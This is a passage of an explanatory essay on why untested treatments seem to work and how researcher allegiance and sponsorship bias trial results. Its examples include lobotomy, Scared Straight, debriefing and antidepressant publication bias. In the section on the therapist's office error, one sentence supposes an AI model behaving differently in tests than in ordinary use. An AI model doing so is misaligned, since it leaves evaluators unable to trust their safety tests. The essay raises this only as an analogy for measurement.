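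Matched comparisons of lobotomy were less encouraging. In a five-year Canadian study published in 1964, McKenzie and Kaczanowski compared patients who had the operation with similar patients who did not, and found no clear advantage in how many could leave hospital. Lobotomy had spread without a randomised trial, and matching cannot remove differences that nobody recorded. So the evidence that lobotomy failed to help is weaker than the evidence against insulin comas.

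The evidence of harm is much stronger. Survivors were often apathetic, incontinent or epileptic, and these injuries could appear soon after the operation. Surgeons could recognise many of them without a control group if they counted lost initiative as an injury rather than as calm.

### Scared Straight and debriefing

Programmes outside hospitals have gone through the same sequence. In the 1970s, prisoners serving life sentences at Rahway State Prison in New Jersey began meeting teenagers who were in trouble with the police. The prisoners shouted at the teenagers and described rape and murder in prison, hoping to frighten them away from crime. A 1978 documentary, *Scared Straight!*, followed 17 teenagers and reported that 16 had stayed out of trouble for three months. The film won an Academy Award, and dozens of American jurisdictions copied the programme.

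James Finckenauer, a criminologist at Rutgers University, compared 46 young people who went to the prison with 35 who did not. Within six months, 41% of those who went had committed a new offence, compared with 11% of the others. The agencies that sent the teenagers did not always follow his random assignments, so the result might have been misleading. But Anthony Petrosino and colleagues later reviewed nine trials of such programmes for the Cochrane Collaboration, an international network that reviews medical and social research. In the seven trials they could combine, taking part raised the odds of a new offence by a factor of about 1.7. If 30 in 100 teenagers would have offended without the visit, about 42 in 100 would have offended with it.

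The people running the programme had seen frightened teenagers, most of whom stayed out of trouble for a while, but most would have done so anyway. If 70 in 100 would have stayed out of trouble without the programme and it turned 12 of them towards crime, its organisers would still have seen 58 apparent successes. They had no way of knowing which offenders would have stayed out of trouble without the programme.

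Psychological debriefing was a gentler treatment with a similar problem. Jeffrey Mitchell, a firefighter and paramedic turned psychologist, described it in 1983 as a structured group session for emergency workers soon after a traumatic event. Others adapted it for individual victims of accidents and violence. People talked through what had happened and how they felt, and many said it had helped. Their distress usually declined over the next few months, as it does for most people after such events.

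Jonathan Bisson and colleagues randomly assigned burn patients in Wales to a single debriefing session or to none. Thirteen months later, 26% of the debriefed patients had post-traumatic stress disorder, compared with 9% of the controls. The debriefed patients happened to have more severe burns, which may account for some of the gap. In a trial with road accident victims, however, Richard Mayou and colleagues found that after three years, people with severe early symptoms had recovered if they were not debriefed but remained ill if they were. Suzanna Rose and colleagues concluded in a 2002 Cochrane review that single sessions did not prevent the disorder and that compulsory debriefing should stop.

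Defenders of debriefing objected that most of the trials had tested single sessions with injured individuals, while Mitchell had designed his method for groups of emergency workers as one part of a larger programme. They were right about what the trials covered. There is fairly good evidence that early sessions can harm accident victims, but Mitchell's original programme remains unvalidated.

### When a treatment needs no trial

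Insulin failed against schizophrenia, but it works so well against diabetes that nobody needed a randomised trial to recognise it. Before 1922, children with type 1 diabetes wasted away and died, usually within a year or two. In January 1922, doctors in Toronto injected a purified insulin extract into Leonard Thompson, a 14-year-old who was close to death. His blood sugar fell by more than three quarters within a day. Other dying children recovered in the following months, and they relapsed if the supply ran out.

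In *When are randomised trials unnecessary?* (2007), Paul Glasziou and colleagues compare the effect of a treatment to a signal and the natural ups and downs of the illness to noise. If a stable or steadily worsening illness changes sharply soon after treatment, the signal can be strong enough to rule out other explanations. They suggest a rough threshold of a rate ratio of at least ten, meaning the outcome occurs at least ten times as often, or ten times as fast, with the treatment as without it.

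The threshold is so high because other explanations can more easily account for smaller differences. For better health alone to explain a tenfold difference in recovery, good health would have to be at least ten times as common among the treated patients as among the rest, and make recovery at least ten times as likely. Doctors would notice a difference that large. A ratio of 1.1, as in the invented back-pain clinic where 60% recovered against 55%, could come from a slight difference that nobody noticed.

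Peto and Pike describe a similar exception in *Design and analysis of randomized clinical trials requiring prolonged observation*. If a new treatment cures almost everyone who would previously have died, they write, historical controls may be enough to demonstrate it. Both exceptions still require a comparison. The doctors in Toronto knew very well what happened to untreated children, so those children served as the control group.

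Few treatments come near the threshold. Schizophrenia, teenage offending and distress after an accident vary a great deal from person to person and often improve without help.

The rule also covers only the outcome that the doctor observes. The heart-rhythm drugs quickly and visibly suppressed extra beats, so they might well have passed a signal-to-noise test on that measure while they were killing patients. In contrast, doctors who gave insulin to children with diabetes could see that the children survived.

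Weaker uncontrolled evidence can also turn out to be right. *The Impact of Randomized Clinical Trials on Health Policy and Medical Practice* (Gelband, 1983) gives the example of lumpectomy, which treats breast cancer by removing the tumour and a little surrounding tissue instead of the whole breast. Doctors first suspected it might be effective when they reviewed past clinic records, and a randomised trial then confirmed its value.

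### Are randomised trials much better than other studies?

Some researchers think the case against non-randomised evidence is exaggerated. In a 2014 Cochrane review, Andrew Anglemyer and colleagues collected 14 earlier analyses that compared randomised trials with observational studies, in which researchers record what happens without assigning treatments. The average ratio of the effect in observational studies to the effect in trials was 1.08 (confidence interval 0.96 to 1.22), where 1 would mean perfect agreement. Strayhorn cites an earlier comparison by John Concato and colleagues of 99 studies on five medical topics, which found the average results "remarkably similar".

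Observational studies can be wrong about individual treatments even if they agree with randomised trials on average. If they doubled the apparent effect of some treatments and halved that of others, the average ratio could still be 1. Moroz and colleagues cite a 1986 study that matched randomised cancer trials with historically controlled ones and found that survival differed by more than 10% in 38% of the pairs.

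Still, the Cochrane result is good evidence that randomisation is not always essential. Some famous disagreements between observational studies and randomised trials also turn out to be smaller than they first appeared. Observational studies had suggested that hormone therapy protected women's hearts after menopause, and a large randomised trial contradicted them. Much of the difference disappeared when Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the observational data with methods closer to the trial's and accounted for how long after menopause the women had started treatment.

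These findings don't extend to case series, because every study in these comparisons had a control group. That let the researchers estimate the treatment's effect and compare it with the trial's estimate. They could also adjust for differences in age or health between the groups. A case series has no control group, so it gives no estimate of effect that a comparison like Anglemyer's could include. Evidence that careful cohort studies come close to randomised trials doesn't show that case series do.

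Strayhorn proposes making a series of treated patients more useful by predicting how each patient would have done without the new treatment, using statistical models built from the records of patients who received standard care or no treatment. The difference between the predicted and actual outcomes would estimate the treatment's effect. This could work for an illness whose course doctors can predict well from what they measure. The method is still a historical control, though a more refined one, and it has the weakness that Sacks and his colleagues found if the new patients differ from the earlier ones in some way that the model leaves out.

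Strayhorn also has serious criticisms of randomised trials. Their participants are volunteers, who may not resemble ordinary patients. Participants in psychotherapy trials know which treatment they got, and those who wanted the other one may do worse out of disappointment. Trials also tend to be short. In three large trials for anxious, depressed or obsessive children, the randomised comparison between some or all of the groups lasted only 12 weeks, though these conditions can last for years.

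The psychologist Jonathan Shedler makes a related criticism in *Where Is the Evidence for "Evidence-Based" Therapy?* (2018). He argues that researchers exclude most patients who apply, that most of those they treat do not get well and stay well, and that researchers often compare a favoured therapy with a sham that no competent therapist would offer. He is right that a weak comparison can make a mediocre therapy look good. But the problem calls for a better control group, and treating patients without one does not solve it.

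Randomised trials can also simply be wrong. Ioannidis (2006), in *Evolution and Translation of Research Findings*, notes that the median randomised trial had only 80 patients and calculates what this implies when most of the treatments under test don't work. Suppose that researchers test 1,100 treatments, of which 100 work, and that each trial is so small that it has a 20% chance of detecting a real benefit. They will find 20 of the treatments that work. At the usual 5% significance level, they will also find "benefits" in 50 of the 1,000 that don't. The share of positive results that are true is

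20 / (20 + 50) ≈ 29%

This happens even without bias. In intensive care medicine, a review that Strayhorn cites looked at 66 practices or trials that other researchers had tried to reproduce, and more than half of the attempts gave results inconsistent with the original. So a single small trial is not enough to call a treatment proven or refuted. The problem is worse with a case series, whose author can report a high success rate for all 1,000 useless treatments if patients tend to improve on their own.

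### Why the record gives no failure rate for a new treatment

We can't tell from insulin comas, lobotomy, Scared Straight and debriefing how often treatments adopted without trials fail, because people remember these four for having failed. Historians and critics compiled the well-known lists of discredited therapies by looking for failures. Every treatment on those lists therefore failed, and the lists leave out treatments that turned out well, such as lumpectomy and insulin for diabetes.

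The reversal studies are better because they reviewed every trial in certain journals and counted confirmations as well as reversals. But the trials were already a selected group, since somebody had to think each practice worth testing. A doctor is more likely to test a practice he doubts than one whose benefits are obvious, and nobody will randomise patients to surgery with or without general anaesthesia. On the other hand, a practice may escape testing because its practitioners are certain of it or make a living from it, as happened with primal therapy, and such practices could be worse than average. Journal editors may also find a surprising reversal more interesting than a confirmation.

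So many medical practices are untested that the failure rate among tested ones may differ greatly from the overall rate. Gelband cites an estimate that controlled trials had shown only 10 to 20% of medical procedures in use to be efficacious. As a hypothetical example, suppose doctors use 1,000 treatments, and researchers have tested 200 of them and found 50 useless. The failure rate among tested treatments is 25%. If 5% of the other 800 are useless, the overall rate is 9%. If 60% of them are useless, it is 53%. The results of the existing trials would be the same in both cases.

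An unbiased rate would require listing treatments when doctors first adopted them, before their outcomes were known, and then running adequate trials of all of them or a random sample. Without that, neither the 24% from the general journals nor the 80% from the six therapies can serve as the probability that a new treatment will fail. The comparisons by Grace and Sacks support the narrower prediction that a treatment's apparent benefit will usually shrink when researchers use a randomised control group instead of a historical one or none.

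## Why do practitioners see improvement that the treatment did not cause?

Patients can seem better when they are not, and real improvement often has a cause other than the treatment. In *Why Ineffective Psychotherapies Appear to Work* (2014), the psychologist Scott Lilienfeld and colleagues list 26 ways a useless therapy can look effective. They group these into three classes: perceived change where there is none, real change caused by something outside the treatment, and real change from features most treatments share, such as attention and hope. Any of the 26 can mislead an honest, competent therapist. Eight are especially important for reading a case series, and researchers have a safeguard against each.

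### Improvement that isn't there

Demand characteristics are cues from which people infer what answer or behaviour others expect of them. A patient who likes her therapist and has paid for six months in advance will find it awkward to say that nothing has changed. Hartman describes how the two can convince each other that the treatment worked. The therapist expects good news, asks questions that invite it, and grows more confident on hearing it. The patient notices the therapist's pleasure and becomes more confident too. If Joseph Hart was right that Janov's patients faked their primals, they were probably responding to similar pressure. Researchers can reduce the problem by having someone outside the clinic collect the answers, anonymously if possible. They can also give the control group an equally convincing sham treatment, so that both groups feel the same pressure to report improvement.

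Therapists also tend to judge a patient's progress by what they see in the session, which Lilienfeld and colleagues call the therapist's office error. A man with social anxiety may chat easily with a therapist he has known for a year and still eat lunch alone every day. The therapist sees less than 1% of his waking week. Janov's blood-pressure readings had this weakness because he took them around the sessions. AI developers face a similar problem if a model behaves differently in tests than in ordinary use. Evaluators can guard against this error by measuring the outcome where it matters, for example by counting days at work or asking the patient's family. Researchers evaluating Scared Straight did this by counting new offences instead of judging how frightened the teenagers looked.

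Selective attrition occurs when the patients who leave a treatment early differ from those who stay. Suppose that 100 patients start a therapy and 40 of them improve. If 10 of those 40 leave early, along with 40 of the 60 who did not improve, then 30 of the remaining 50 patients have improved. The therapist sees a success rate of 60%, although only 40% of the patients who started improved. Researchers guard against this with an intention-to-treat analysis, which counts every patient in the group they were assigned to, whether or not they finished. They still have to trace the patients who left or guess their outcomes, as readers of Videgård's study have to do for his five missing patients.

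Even when all the patients stay, a therapist may pay unequal attention to their good and bad results. Hartman describes how students from Dartmouth and Princeton watched the same film of a bad-tempered 1951 football game between their colleges, and each side blamed the other team more than the recorded statistics justified. Similarly, a therapist looking for recovery can treat a good week as progress and a bad week as a temporary setback. Researchers guard against this by choosing the outcome measure in advance, recording it for every patient and blinding whoever judges it.

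### Improvement with another cause

Many people recover from psychological problems without treatment, which doctors call spontaneous remission. In 1952 the British psychologist Hans Eysenck argued that about two thirds of people with neuroses improved within two years whether or not they had psychotherapy. His untreated patients were a weak historical control, and later controlled trials found that psychotherapy does generally help. Clement (2013), in *Practice-Based Evidence*, averaged 27 reviews of controlled studies and found an effect of 0.76 standard deviations (a measure of how widely patients' scores vary). But Eysenck was right that therapists could not show that psychotherapy helped without a comparison group, ideally patients randomly assigned to no treatment or a waiting list.

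Regression to the mean can produce improvement even if nobody recovers for good. People selected for an extreme score will, on average, have a less extreme score the next time. Anxiety, pain and low mood fluctuate, and people tend to seek help when they feel worst, so their next score will probably be better whatever the clinic does.

Suppose that people with an anxiety disorder score 50 on average on a questionnaire, where higher scores are worse, with a standard deviation of 10. Suppose also that the correlation between a person's scores a month apart is 0.6, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. A clinic accepts people who score 70. Without any treatment, their expected score a month later is

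50 + 0.6 × (70 − 50) = 62

The average patient has improved by 8 points. Individual patients will vary around 62 with a standard deviation of

10 × √(1 − 0.6²) = 8

If the scores follow a bell curve and the clinic counts a drop of at least 5 points as an improvement, about 65% of these untreated patients will improve and about 5% will get worse by at least that much. The clinic could therefore publish a case series with a success rate of about 65% without treating anyone.

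The effect is smaller when scores are more stable. With a correlation of 0.9, the expected drop is only 2 points. The effect also depends on how the clinic selects patients, because people who enter with an average score are not expected to score higher or lower the next time. A randomised control group removes the error if all the patients had to meet the same entry score, since both groups will drop by about the same amount. A clinic without a control group can remove much of the effect by scoring patients a second time before treatment and measuring change from that second score.

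Patients also often try several treatments at once. Someone who starts therapy may begin an antidepressant in the same month, and Hartman points out that people frustrated enough to see a practitioner may also start to eat better, sleep more or exercise. If a patient sees three practitioners and gets better, all three can record a success. Randomisation cannot balance treatments that patients take up later, so researchers need to record what else patients are doing, and they sometimes hold it constant across the groups.

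### Improvement that many treatments would cause

A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from the patient's expectations and the setting of the treatment. Hartman mentions a practitioner's white coat, confident manner and gentle touch as possible sources. The clinic visit does make the patient better, but the ingredient the practitioner believes in may have contributed nothing. Insulin comas are an example, since patients did equally well when doctors used barbiturates instead of insulin.

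A trial can control for the placebo effect by giving some patients a sham treatment, and can measure that effect by leaving a third group untreated. If 60% of patients improve on the treatment, 58% on the sham and 45% with no treatment, the treatment's special ingredient accounts for 2 percentage points and the placebo effect for 13. Without the untreated group, researchers might credit the placebo with all 58%. Hartman cites researchers who believe that most of the improvement usually attributed to placebos is regression to the mean.

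If a treatment is cheap and safe, a therapist can reasonably argue that patients don't care why they feel better. But patients who could get the same benefit from rest and attention should not have to risk a coma for it. The argument is stronger for psychotherapy, where hope and a good relationship with the therapist may be part of how the treatment works. That makes it hard for researchers to design a sham treatment that leaves out only what they want to test.

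### How far therapists misjudge their own results

*A lab test and algorithms for identifying clients at risk* (Hannan, Lambert and colleagues, 2005) compared therapists' predictions for their clients at counselling centres with the actual outcomes. The therapists expected good outcomes for 91% of clients, but 40% had them. They predicted that 3 of 550 clients would get worse, but 40 did. The therapists had identified only one of those 40, according to *An Investigation of Self-Assessment Bias in Mental Health Providers* (Walfish, McAlister and colleagues, 2012).

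The prediction that only 3 clients would get worse is weaker evidence of poor judgment than it looks. Since about 7% of clients got worse, a therapist who predicted that none of the 550 would get worse would have been right about 93% of them. But this doesn't justify predicting good outcomes for 91% of clients. The true rate was 40%, so a therapist who knew nothing about individual clients would have been right more often by predicting that none would have a good outcome.

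Hannan and colleagues also tried a questionnaire, with rules that compared each client's progress with expected progress. This method identified all the clients who ended up worse, 85% of them by the third session. Flagging every client would also identify them all, so the method's value depends on how many false alarms it gives.

Other therapists have predicted better. In *Comparison between clinician and machine learning prediction in a randomized controlled trial*, clinicians predicted which patients would stop injuring themselves and were right 63% of the time. A statistical model was right 67% of the time, but the difference was small enough to be chance. Predicting that everyone would stop would have been right 49% of the time, so the clinicians had learned something about their patients. However, the study found no sign that their more confident predictions were more accurate, or that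 they improved as they treated more patients.

Therapists also rate themselves highly compared with their colleagues. Walfish and colleagues surveyed 129 mental health professionals in private practice, who on average placed themselves at the 80th percentile of their profession. None rated themselves below the 50th. Only 26% of the people they contacted replied, and better therapists may have been more likely to reply, but that could explain the result only if the selection was extreme. An average of 80 would be accurate if, for example, the respondents were a cross-section of the best 40% of therapists.

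The same therapists believed that 77% of their clients improved and fewer than 4% got worse, and nearly half said that none got worse. Walfish and colleagues compare these estimates with a study of about 6,000 patients in routine care, in which a third improved and 8% got worse. *Attitudes of psychotherapists towards their own performance* (Probst, Humer and colleagues, 2022) reports similar answers from 229 Austrian therapists, who thought that under 2% of their patients got worse. Neither survey measured how the therapists' own patients had done, so some therapists may have been right.

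In *Therapist Perceptions of Their Own Measurement-Based, Problem-Specific Effectiveness* (2023), Constantino, Boswell and colleagues tested whether therapists know how effective they are. They used questionnaires from 1,363 past patients of 50 therapists to class each therapist as effective, neutral or ineffective in 12 areas, such as depression and sleep. The therapists then rated themselves without knowing these results. In 11 of the 12 areas, their ratings matched the data no better than chance. A study of 50 therapists could miss a modest degree of self-knowledge, but it would probably have detected a strong one.

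Constantino and colleagues also found that therapists who overestimated themselves had patients with worse outcomes, and they recommend that training encourage humility. The finding is partly built into the method, because the researchers used the same patients' scores to decide who was overestimating and to measure overall outcomes. A therapist classed as ineffective can overestimate herself but cannot underestimate herself, and the reverse is true of one classed as effective. Overconfidence may well harm patients, but this comparison is weak evidence that it does.

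### Why experience can strengthen a false belief

Experiments on causal illusions, in which people believe that one thing causes another when the two are unrelated, suggest that therapists can become less likely to discover their mistakes as they treat more people.

Blanco, Barberia and Matute (2014), in *The Lack of Side Effects of an Ineffective Treatment*, asked 74 psychology students to imagine that they were emergency doctors with an unproven drug. Each student saw 50 fictitious patients and chose whether to give each one the drug. The program made 35 of the 50 recover whatever the student did, so the drug had no effect. The researchers told one group that the drug left a severe, permanent rash, and told the other group nothing about side effects. The students who were told nothing gave the drug about 34 percentage points more often and rated it about 22 points more effective on a scale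 from 0 to 100.

As with the back-pain clinic, the drug's estimated effect is the difference between two recovery rates:

Δp = a / (a + b) − c / (c + d)

Here *a* and *b* are the numbers of treated patients who did and did not recover, and *c* and *d* are the same numbers for untreated patients. A student who treats 40 of the 50 patients will typically see 28 of them recover, along with 7 of the 10 left untreated:

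28 / 40 − 7 / 10 = 0

A student who treats only 10 patients will also get a difference of zero, but will have seen just 7 recoveries follow the drug instead of 28. *Bridging the divide between causal illusions in the laboratory* (Chow, Colagiuri and Livesey, 2019) reviews the research and explains that people give too much weight to these coincidences. The illusion is therefore strongest when people use a remedy often and the illness usually gets better anyway. The review describes a classic experiment in which people pressed a button that had no effect on a green light. They were more likely to think they controlled the light if it came on often.

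A practitioner who treats every patient is in a worse position than the students, because she cannot calculate Δp. Every recovery adds to *a*, and the more patients she treats, the more recoveries she will remember. Chow and colleagues point out that believing in a treatment and using it can reinforce each other. They also cite an experiment in which people who had come to believe in a bogus treatment then had difficulty recognising that another treatment worked.

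Students in the study by Blanco and colleagues chose how often to use the drug, so some may have used it more because they already believed in it. But earlier experimenters had controlled how often people used a remedy and found that more use led to stronger belief. A bigger limitation is that real patients improve by degrees, while the patients in most of these experiments either recover or don't. Gradual improvement is harder to judge and leaves a practitioner more room to see what she expects. On the other hand, a doctor has years of training and much more at stake than a student at a computer. The experiments show how a false belief can arise, not how many doctors hold one.

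### The case for practice-based evidence

Some therapists think researchers rely too heavily on controlled trials and should pay more attention to practice-based evidence, the results therapists collect during ordinary treatment. Clement, who kept such records for 45 years, argues that trials reveal little about private practice, where most American psychologists work if they treat patients full-time. He has a good point. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (de Jong, Douglas et al., 2024) cites a direct comparison in which patients in routine care did about 12% worse than patients in trials. A therapy that succeeds in a trial can still fail in a particular clinic, and the clinic will find out only if it measures its own results.

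Clement's record is far more careful than Janov's. He reports that of the 1,599 patients for whom he had results, 68% improved, 31% did not change and about 1% got worse. He also reports that he did not become more effective over the years, which a therapist advertising himself would probably have left out. But he had no control group, and the imaginary anxiety clinic had a 65% success rate without treating anyone.

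Only about 35% of patients rated themselves at the end of treatment, and Clement scored the rest from his files. He concludes that patients judged the outcomes more favourably than he did, because their ratings averaged 4.43 out of 5 and his averaged 3.78, but the two averages describe different patients. Many people had stopped coming without a final interview, and selective attrition may explain the gap if those who stayed to complete the form were doing better.

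Clement also compares the average improvement in 18 reviews of studies that measured patients before and after therapy, 1.35 standard deviations, with the 0.76 from controlled studies. He infers that the controlled studies greatly underestimate how much patients improve, but those studies had already subtracted the control groups' improvement. If the control groups improved by about 0.6, both figures could be correct. This subtraction is only rough, because the reviews covered different studies.

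Lilienfeld and colleagues concede that therapists' observations in practice are a valuable source of ideas, but object when therapists treat the same observations as a test of those ideas. Defenders of practice-based evidence could accept this and still find many uses for routine records, which can also help therapists correct themselves.

De Jong and colleagues review progress feedback, in which patients regularly fill in a standard questionnaire and the therapist sees the results. In one trial, therapists without feedback overestimated their patients' chances of success at the first, fifth and tenth sessions. Therapists who received warnings about patients doing badly, and advice on how to respond, had lowered their expectations by the tenth session, and their patients did better. Across 58 studies, feedback reduced symptoms by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, a small gain from an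 inexpensive measure. This may be an overestimate, because most studies judged success by the same questionnaire patients had filled in throughout treatment, which could have prompted them to report progress.

In a randomized trial, Constantino and colleagues used routine records of therapists' past results to match 99 patients with therapists who had a good record on those patients' main problems. The clinics assigned another 119 patients in the usual way. Over up to 16 weeks, the matched patients improved by 0.75 standard deviations more than the others, a much larger gain than feedback has produced. One of the researchers runs the company that owns the questionnaire, so an independent team should repeat the trial before clinics rely on it.

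## Does it matter who runs the study?

A good design and a disinterested researcher don't always go together. The trial that matched patients with therapists used random assignment, but one of its researchers had a commercial interest in the result. The developers of the Nurse–Family Partnership, an American programme in which nurses visit low-income mothers during and after pregnancy, began a randomised trial in 1977. They spent four years raising $7 million to repeat it in another city, because they thought one trial was too little to base policy on. Videgård did not invent primal therapy, but his study of it had no control group.

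AI companies have a stake in the results of their own safety tests, but the best evidence on whether such a stake affects reported results comes from psychotherapy, medicine, education and crime prevention. In all four fields, people with a stake in a treatment tend to report better results than people without one, often even when their study designs are equally good, and researchers still disagree about why.

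### Therapists and their favourite therapies

The allegiance effect is the tendency of studies to favour the treatment their authors developed or believe in. In *The Researcher's Own Therapy Allegiances*, Luborsky, Diguer and colleagues (1999) examined 29 studies that compared psychotherapies. They rated each researcher's allegiance from the published article, from the opinions of colleagues who knew the researcher well, and from the researcher's own answers. Which therapy did better, and by how much, varied between studies, and the three ratings together explained 69% of that variance.

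If that figure is right, a reader could have predicted most of the results by asking the researchers which therapy they preferred. But the ratings were collected for a review of finished studies, so the researchers and their colleagues presumably knew which therapy had done better. A researcher may come to prefer a therapy because it did well in her trial.

Later estimates are much lower. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined 30 meta-analyses (studies that pool the results of other studies) and found an average correlation of 0.262 between allegiance and outcome. Allegiance therefore explains about 7% of the variance in outcomes (the square of the correlation). An effect of this size can still change the result of many comparisons. If two therapies each won half of all comparisons, and half of the researchers favoured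 each one, a correlation of 0.262 would mean that the researcher's favourite won about 63% of the time.

Munder and colleagues also found that the size of the correlation depended on whether the reviewers believed in allegiance bias, so researchers' own beliefs may also bias research on the allegiance effect.

A correlation between researchers' allegiance and their results does not show that allegiance distorts the results, because researchers might prefer the therapies that really are better. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested this explanation with 29 comparisons between versions of trauma-focused therapy that appear to be equally effective. If the explanation were right, researchers' preferences should not have predicted the results of these comparisons, but they explained 12% of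 the variance.

This is good evidence against the idea that allegiance only reflects real differences between therapies. It is weaker evidence of bias, because a researcher may train and supervise therapists better in the therapy she believes in, so that her patients really do better. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions*, a review of parenting programmes, cites a large study of psychotherapy trials that found a stronger allegiance effect when the developer was an author and also trained or supervised the therapists. Either bias or better training could produce that result.

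### Companies that test their own products

In medicine, the conflict of interest is usually financial. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review of 75 papers, compared manufacturer-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The manufacturers' studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). If 50 in 100 of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64 in 100 of the manufacturers' studies would. The evidence was too imprecise to show whether reported harms differed.

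Cochrane found no difference between manufacturers' studies and independent studies in how well they randomised patients, concealed the sequence of assignments or followed patients up, and the manufacturers' studies were more likely to have adequate blinding. A reader who checked only these safeguards would have trusted the manufacturers' studies at least as much as the independent ones.

Companies could get better results without any bias by dropping weak products early and paying for large trials only of promising ones, but this doesn't explain why the conclusions of their studies agreed with the results less often than in independent studies. Nor does it explain why each company's drug tends to win the company's own trials against competitors, since the drugs cannot all be better than one another. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats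 Olanzapine* (2006), Stephan Heres and colleagues reviewed head-to-head trials of newer antipsychotic drugs and found that the sponsor's drug came out ahead in 90% of the sponsored studies.

### How an honest study can favour its sponsor

Lisa Bero, who co-wrote the Cochrane review, and her colleagues list several ways a sponsor can influence a study, according to Medical Xpress (2017). Without anyone inventing data, the sponsor can frame the question, shape the design, conduct and analysis, report favourable results selectively, or put "spin" on the conclusions.

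Cuijpers and Cristea (2015), in *How to prove that your therapy is effective*, wrote a satirical guide for therapists who are already convinced by clinical experience that their therapy works and only want a trial to confirm it. They advise these therapists to recruit few patients, raise their hopes, and compare the therapy with a waiting list rather than an existing treatment. If the trial still finds no benefit, the therapists can leave it unpublished and wait for one with a better result.

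The advice about waiting lists works because the size of the benefit can depend on what the therapy is compared with. Suppose that 50% of patients improve with a new therapy, 45% with an existing one and 30% on a waiting list. The new therapy's benefit is 20 percentage points in a trial against the waiting list and 5 in a trial against the existing therapy, and both results are accurate. A waiting list may even make people worse. *The Other Side of the Coin* (Locher, Koechlin and colleagues, 2019) describes the suggestion that patients on a waiting list stop using their own ways of coping because they expect an effective treatment soon.

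A sponsor can also choose the dose of the competing drug. In 2000, John Geddes and colleagues analysed 52 trials comparing newer antipsychotics with older ones, often haloperidol. The newer drugs looked better in trials that used a high dose of the older one. When the older drug's dose was equivalent to 12 milligrams of haloperidol a day or less, the newer drugs were no more effective and no better tolerated overall, though they still caused fewer movement problems.

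A developer has similar freedom in choosing outcomes. If a reading programme teaches 50 words and its developer writes a test that uses them, pupils may score well without reading other texts any better. Researchers can also measure many outcomes and report only some. *Effects of emotionally oriented parental interventions* judged several studies to be at high risk of bias because they reported results for only some of the questionnaires they used.

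If a benefit fades, a study's result depends on when the benefit is measured. In 2000, researchers reported that patients taking the painkiller celecoxib had fewer ulcers and ulcer complications over six months than patients taking older painkillers. The research had continued for more than a year, and by the end the advantage in serious complications had largely disappeared. The six-month figures may have been correct, but a doctor prescribing the drug for years needed the later ones.

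Leaving trials unpublished can distort the evidence even when every published trial is sound. In 2008, Erick Turner and colleagues checked how journals had reported 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and researchers published 37 of those. Of the other 36, researchers left 22 unpublished, published 11 as though they were positive, and published only 3 as negative. A doctor reading the journals would have found 48 positive trials out of 51, or 94%, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

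Small trials make this kind of selection easier. Suppose that a therapy has a slight benefit, and that a small trial has a 20% chance of detecting it. A developer who runs five such trials has a good chance of at least one success:

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67%

If the developer publishes only the success, the reported benefit will typically be about twice its true size, because trials this small reach significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. The developer may do this sincerely, since someone who is sure that a therapy works will look for faults in a failed trial and usually find some.

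### Bias or better delivery?

Developers also report better results in crime prevention. In 2005, two researchers reviewed 50 earlier meta-analyses and found 12 that had examined how much influence evaluators had over the programme. In 11 of these, programmes had larger effects when the evaluator was more involved. The researchers then analysed 300 randomised trials. Evaluators with great influence over the programme again reported much larger reductions in reoffending than other evaluators, and a lack of randomisation can't explain the gap in these trials.

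Eisner (2009), in *No Effects in Independent Prevention Trials*, considered two explanations for why developers get better results when they evaluate their own programmes. One, which he called the cynical view, is that developers make choices that bias the results in their favour. The other is that they achieve higher fidelity, meaning they make sure staff deliver the programme properly. Eisner concluded only that the evidence could not rule out a substantial bias.

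Eisner gave four examples of programmes that succeeded in their developers' trials and failed in independent ones. One was Reconnecting Youth, a group programme for teenagers at high risk of drug use. Independent evaluators found that it increased harmful behaviour, and did more harm where staff followed it more closely, so poor delivery cannot explain the result. The developers' original study was not randomised, and more people had refused to join the treated group than the control group, which probably made the programme look better than it was.

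Project ALERT, a school drug-prevention programme, gives some support to the fidelity explanation. Teachers delivered it in the original trials, but adults and teenagers hired from outside the schools delivered it in the independent trial, which found no effect on drug use. The same evaluators later found some effects in groups whose leaders were more conscientious, sociable and confident. But they found this only after the main analysis had shown no effect, so it could be due to chance.

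Joseph Durlak and Emily DuPre reviewed more than 500 studies of prevention programmes in 2008 and concluded that programmes had two to three times the effect when staff delivered them well. That could explain many of the gaps between developers' and outsiders' results, if outsiders usually tested badly delivered versions. But developers can also use this argument to dismiss any unwelcome result. According to Locher and colleagues, Jeffrey Mitchell blamed the failed trials of psychological debriefing on people who had not followed his manual.

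Researchers could distinguish the two readings by varying separately who delivers a programme and who evaluates it.

| Who delivers | Who evaluates | Effect if bias explains the gap | Effect if delivery explains the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Developer | Large | Large |
| Developer | Outsider | Small | Large |
| Outsider | Developer | Large | Small |
| Outsider | Outsider | Small | Small |

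Most studies compare the top row with the bottom row, and both readings predict the same result for that comparison. Researchers could also measure how well staff delivered the programme in each trial and check whether the gap disappears when delivery is equally good. *Standards of Evidence for Efficacy, Effectiveness, and Scale-up Research in Prevention Science* requires later trials to compare their delivery with that of the original ones, which would supply the data for this check.

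One set of trials comes close to the second row. The criminologists Lawrence Sherman and Heather Strang directed seven British trials of restorative justice conferences, in which offenders meet their victims to discuss the crime. Joanna Shapland of Sheffield University evaluated the trials independently and found 27% fewer reconvictions among offenders assigned to the conferences. *Testing for Analysts' Bias in Crime Prevention Experiments* (Sherman and Strang, 2009) compares these trials and another independently evaluated one with four Australian trials that Sherman and Strang evaluated themselves. The average effect was a reduction of 0.19 standard deviations in the eight independently evaluated trials and zero in the other four.

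This shows that developers do not always report better results than outsiders. But the police operation was more disrupted in the Australian trials, and the offenders were mostly of different kinds, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of who ran the evaluation. Sherman and Strang also disclose that Sherman commented on a draft of Shapland's report. He objected that it counted how many people were reconvicted and suggested also counting the number of reconvictions. Shapland then added that analysis, which produced the 27%. Sherman may have been right that it was the better measure, but a developer had still influenced the choice of outcome after the results were known.

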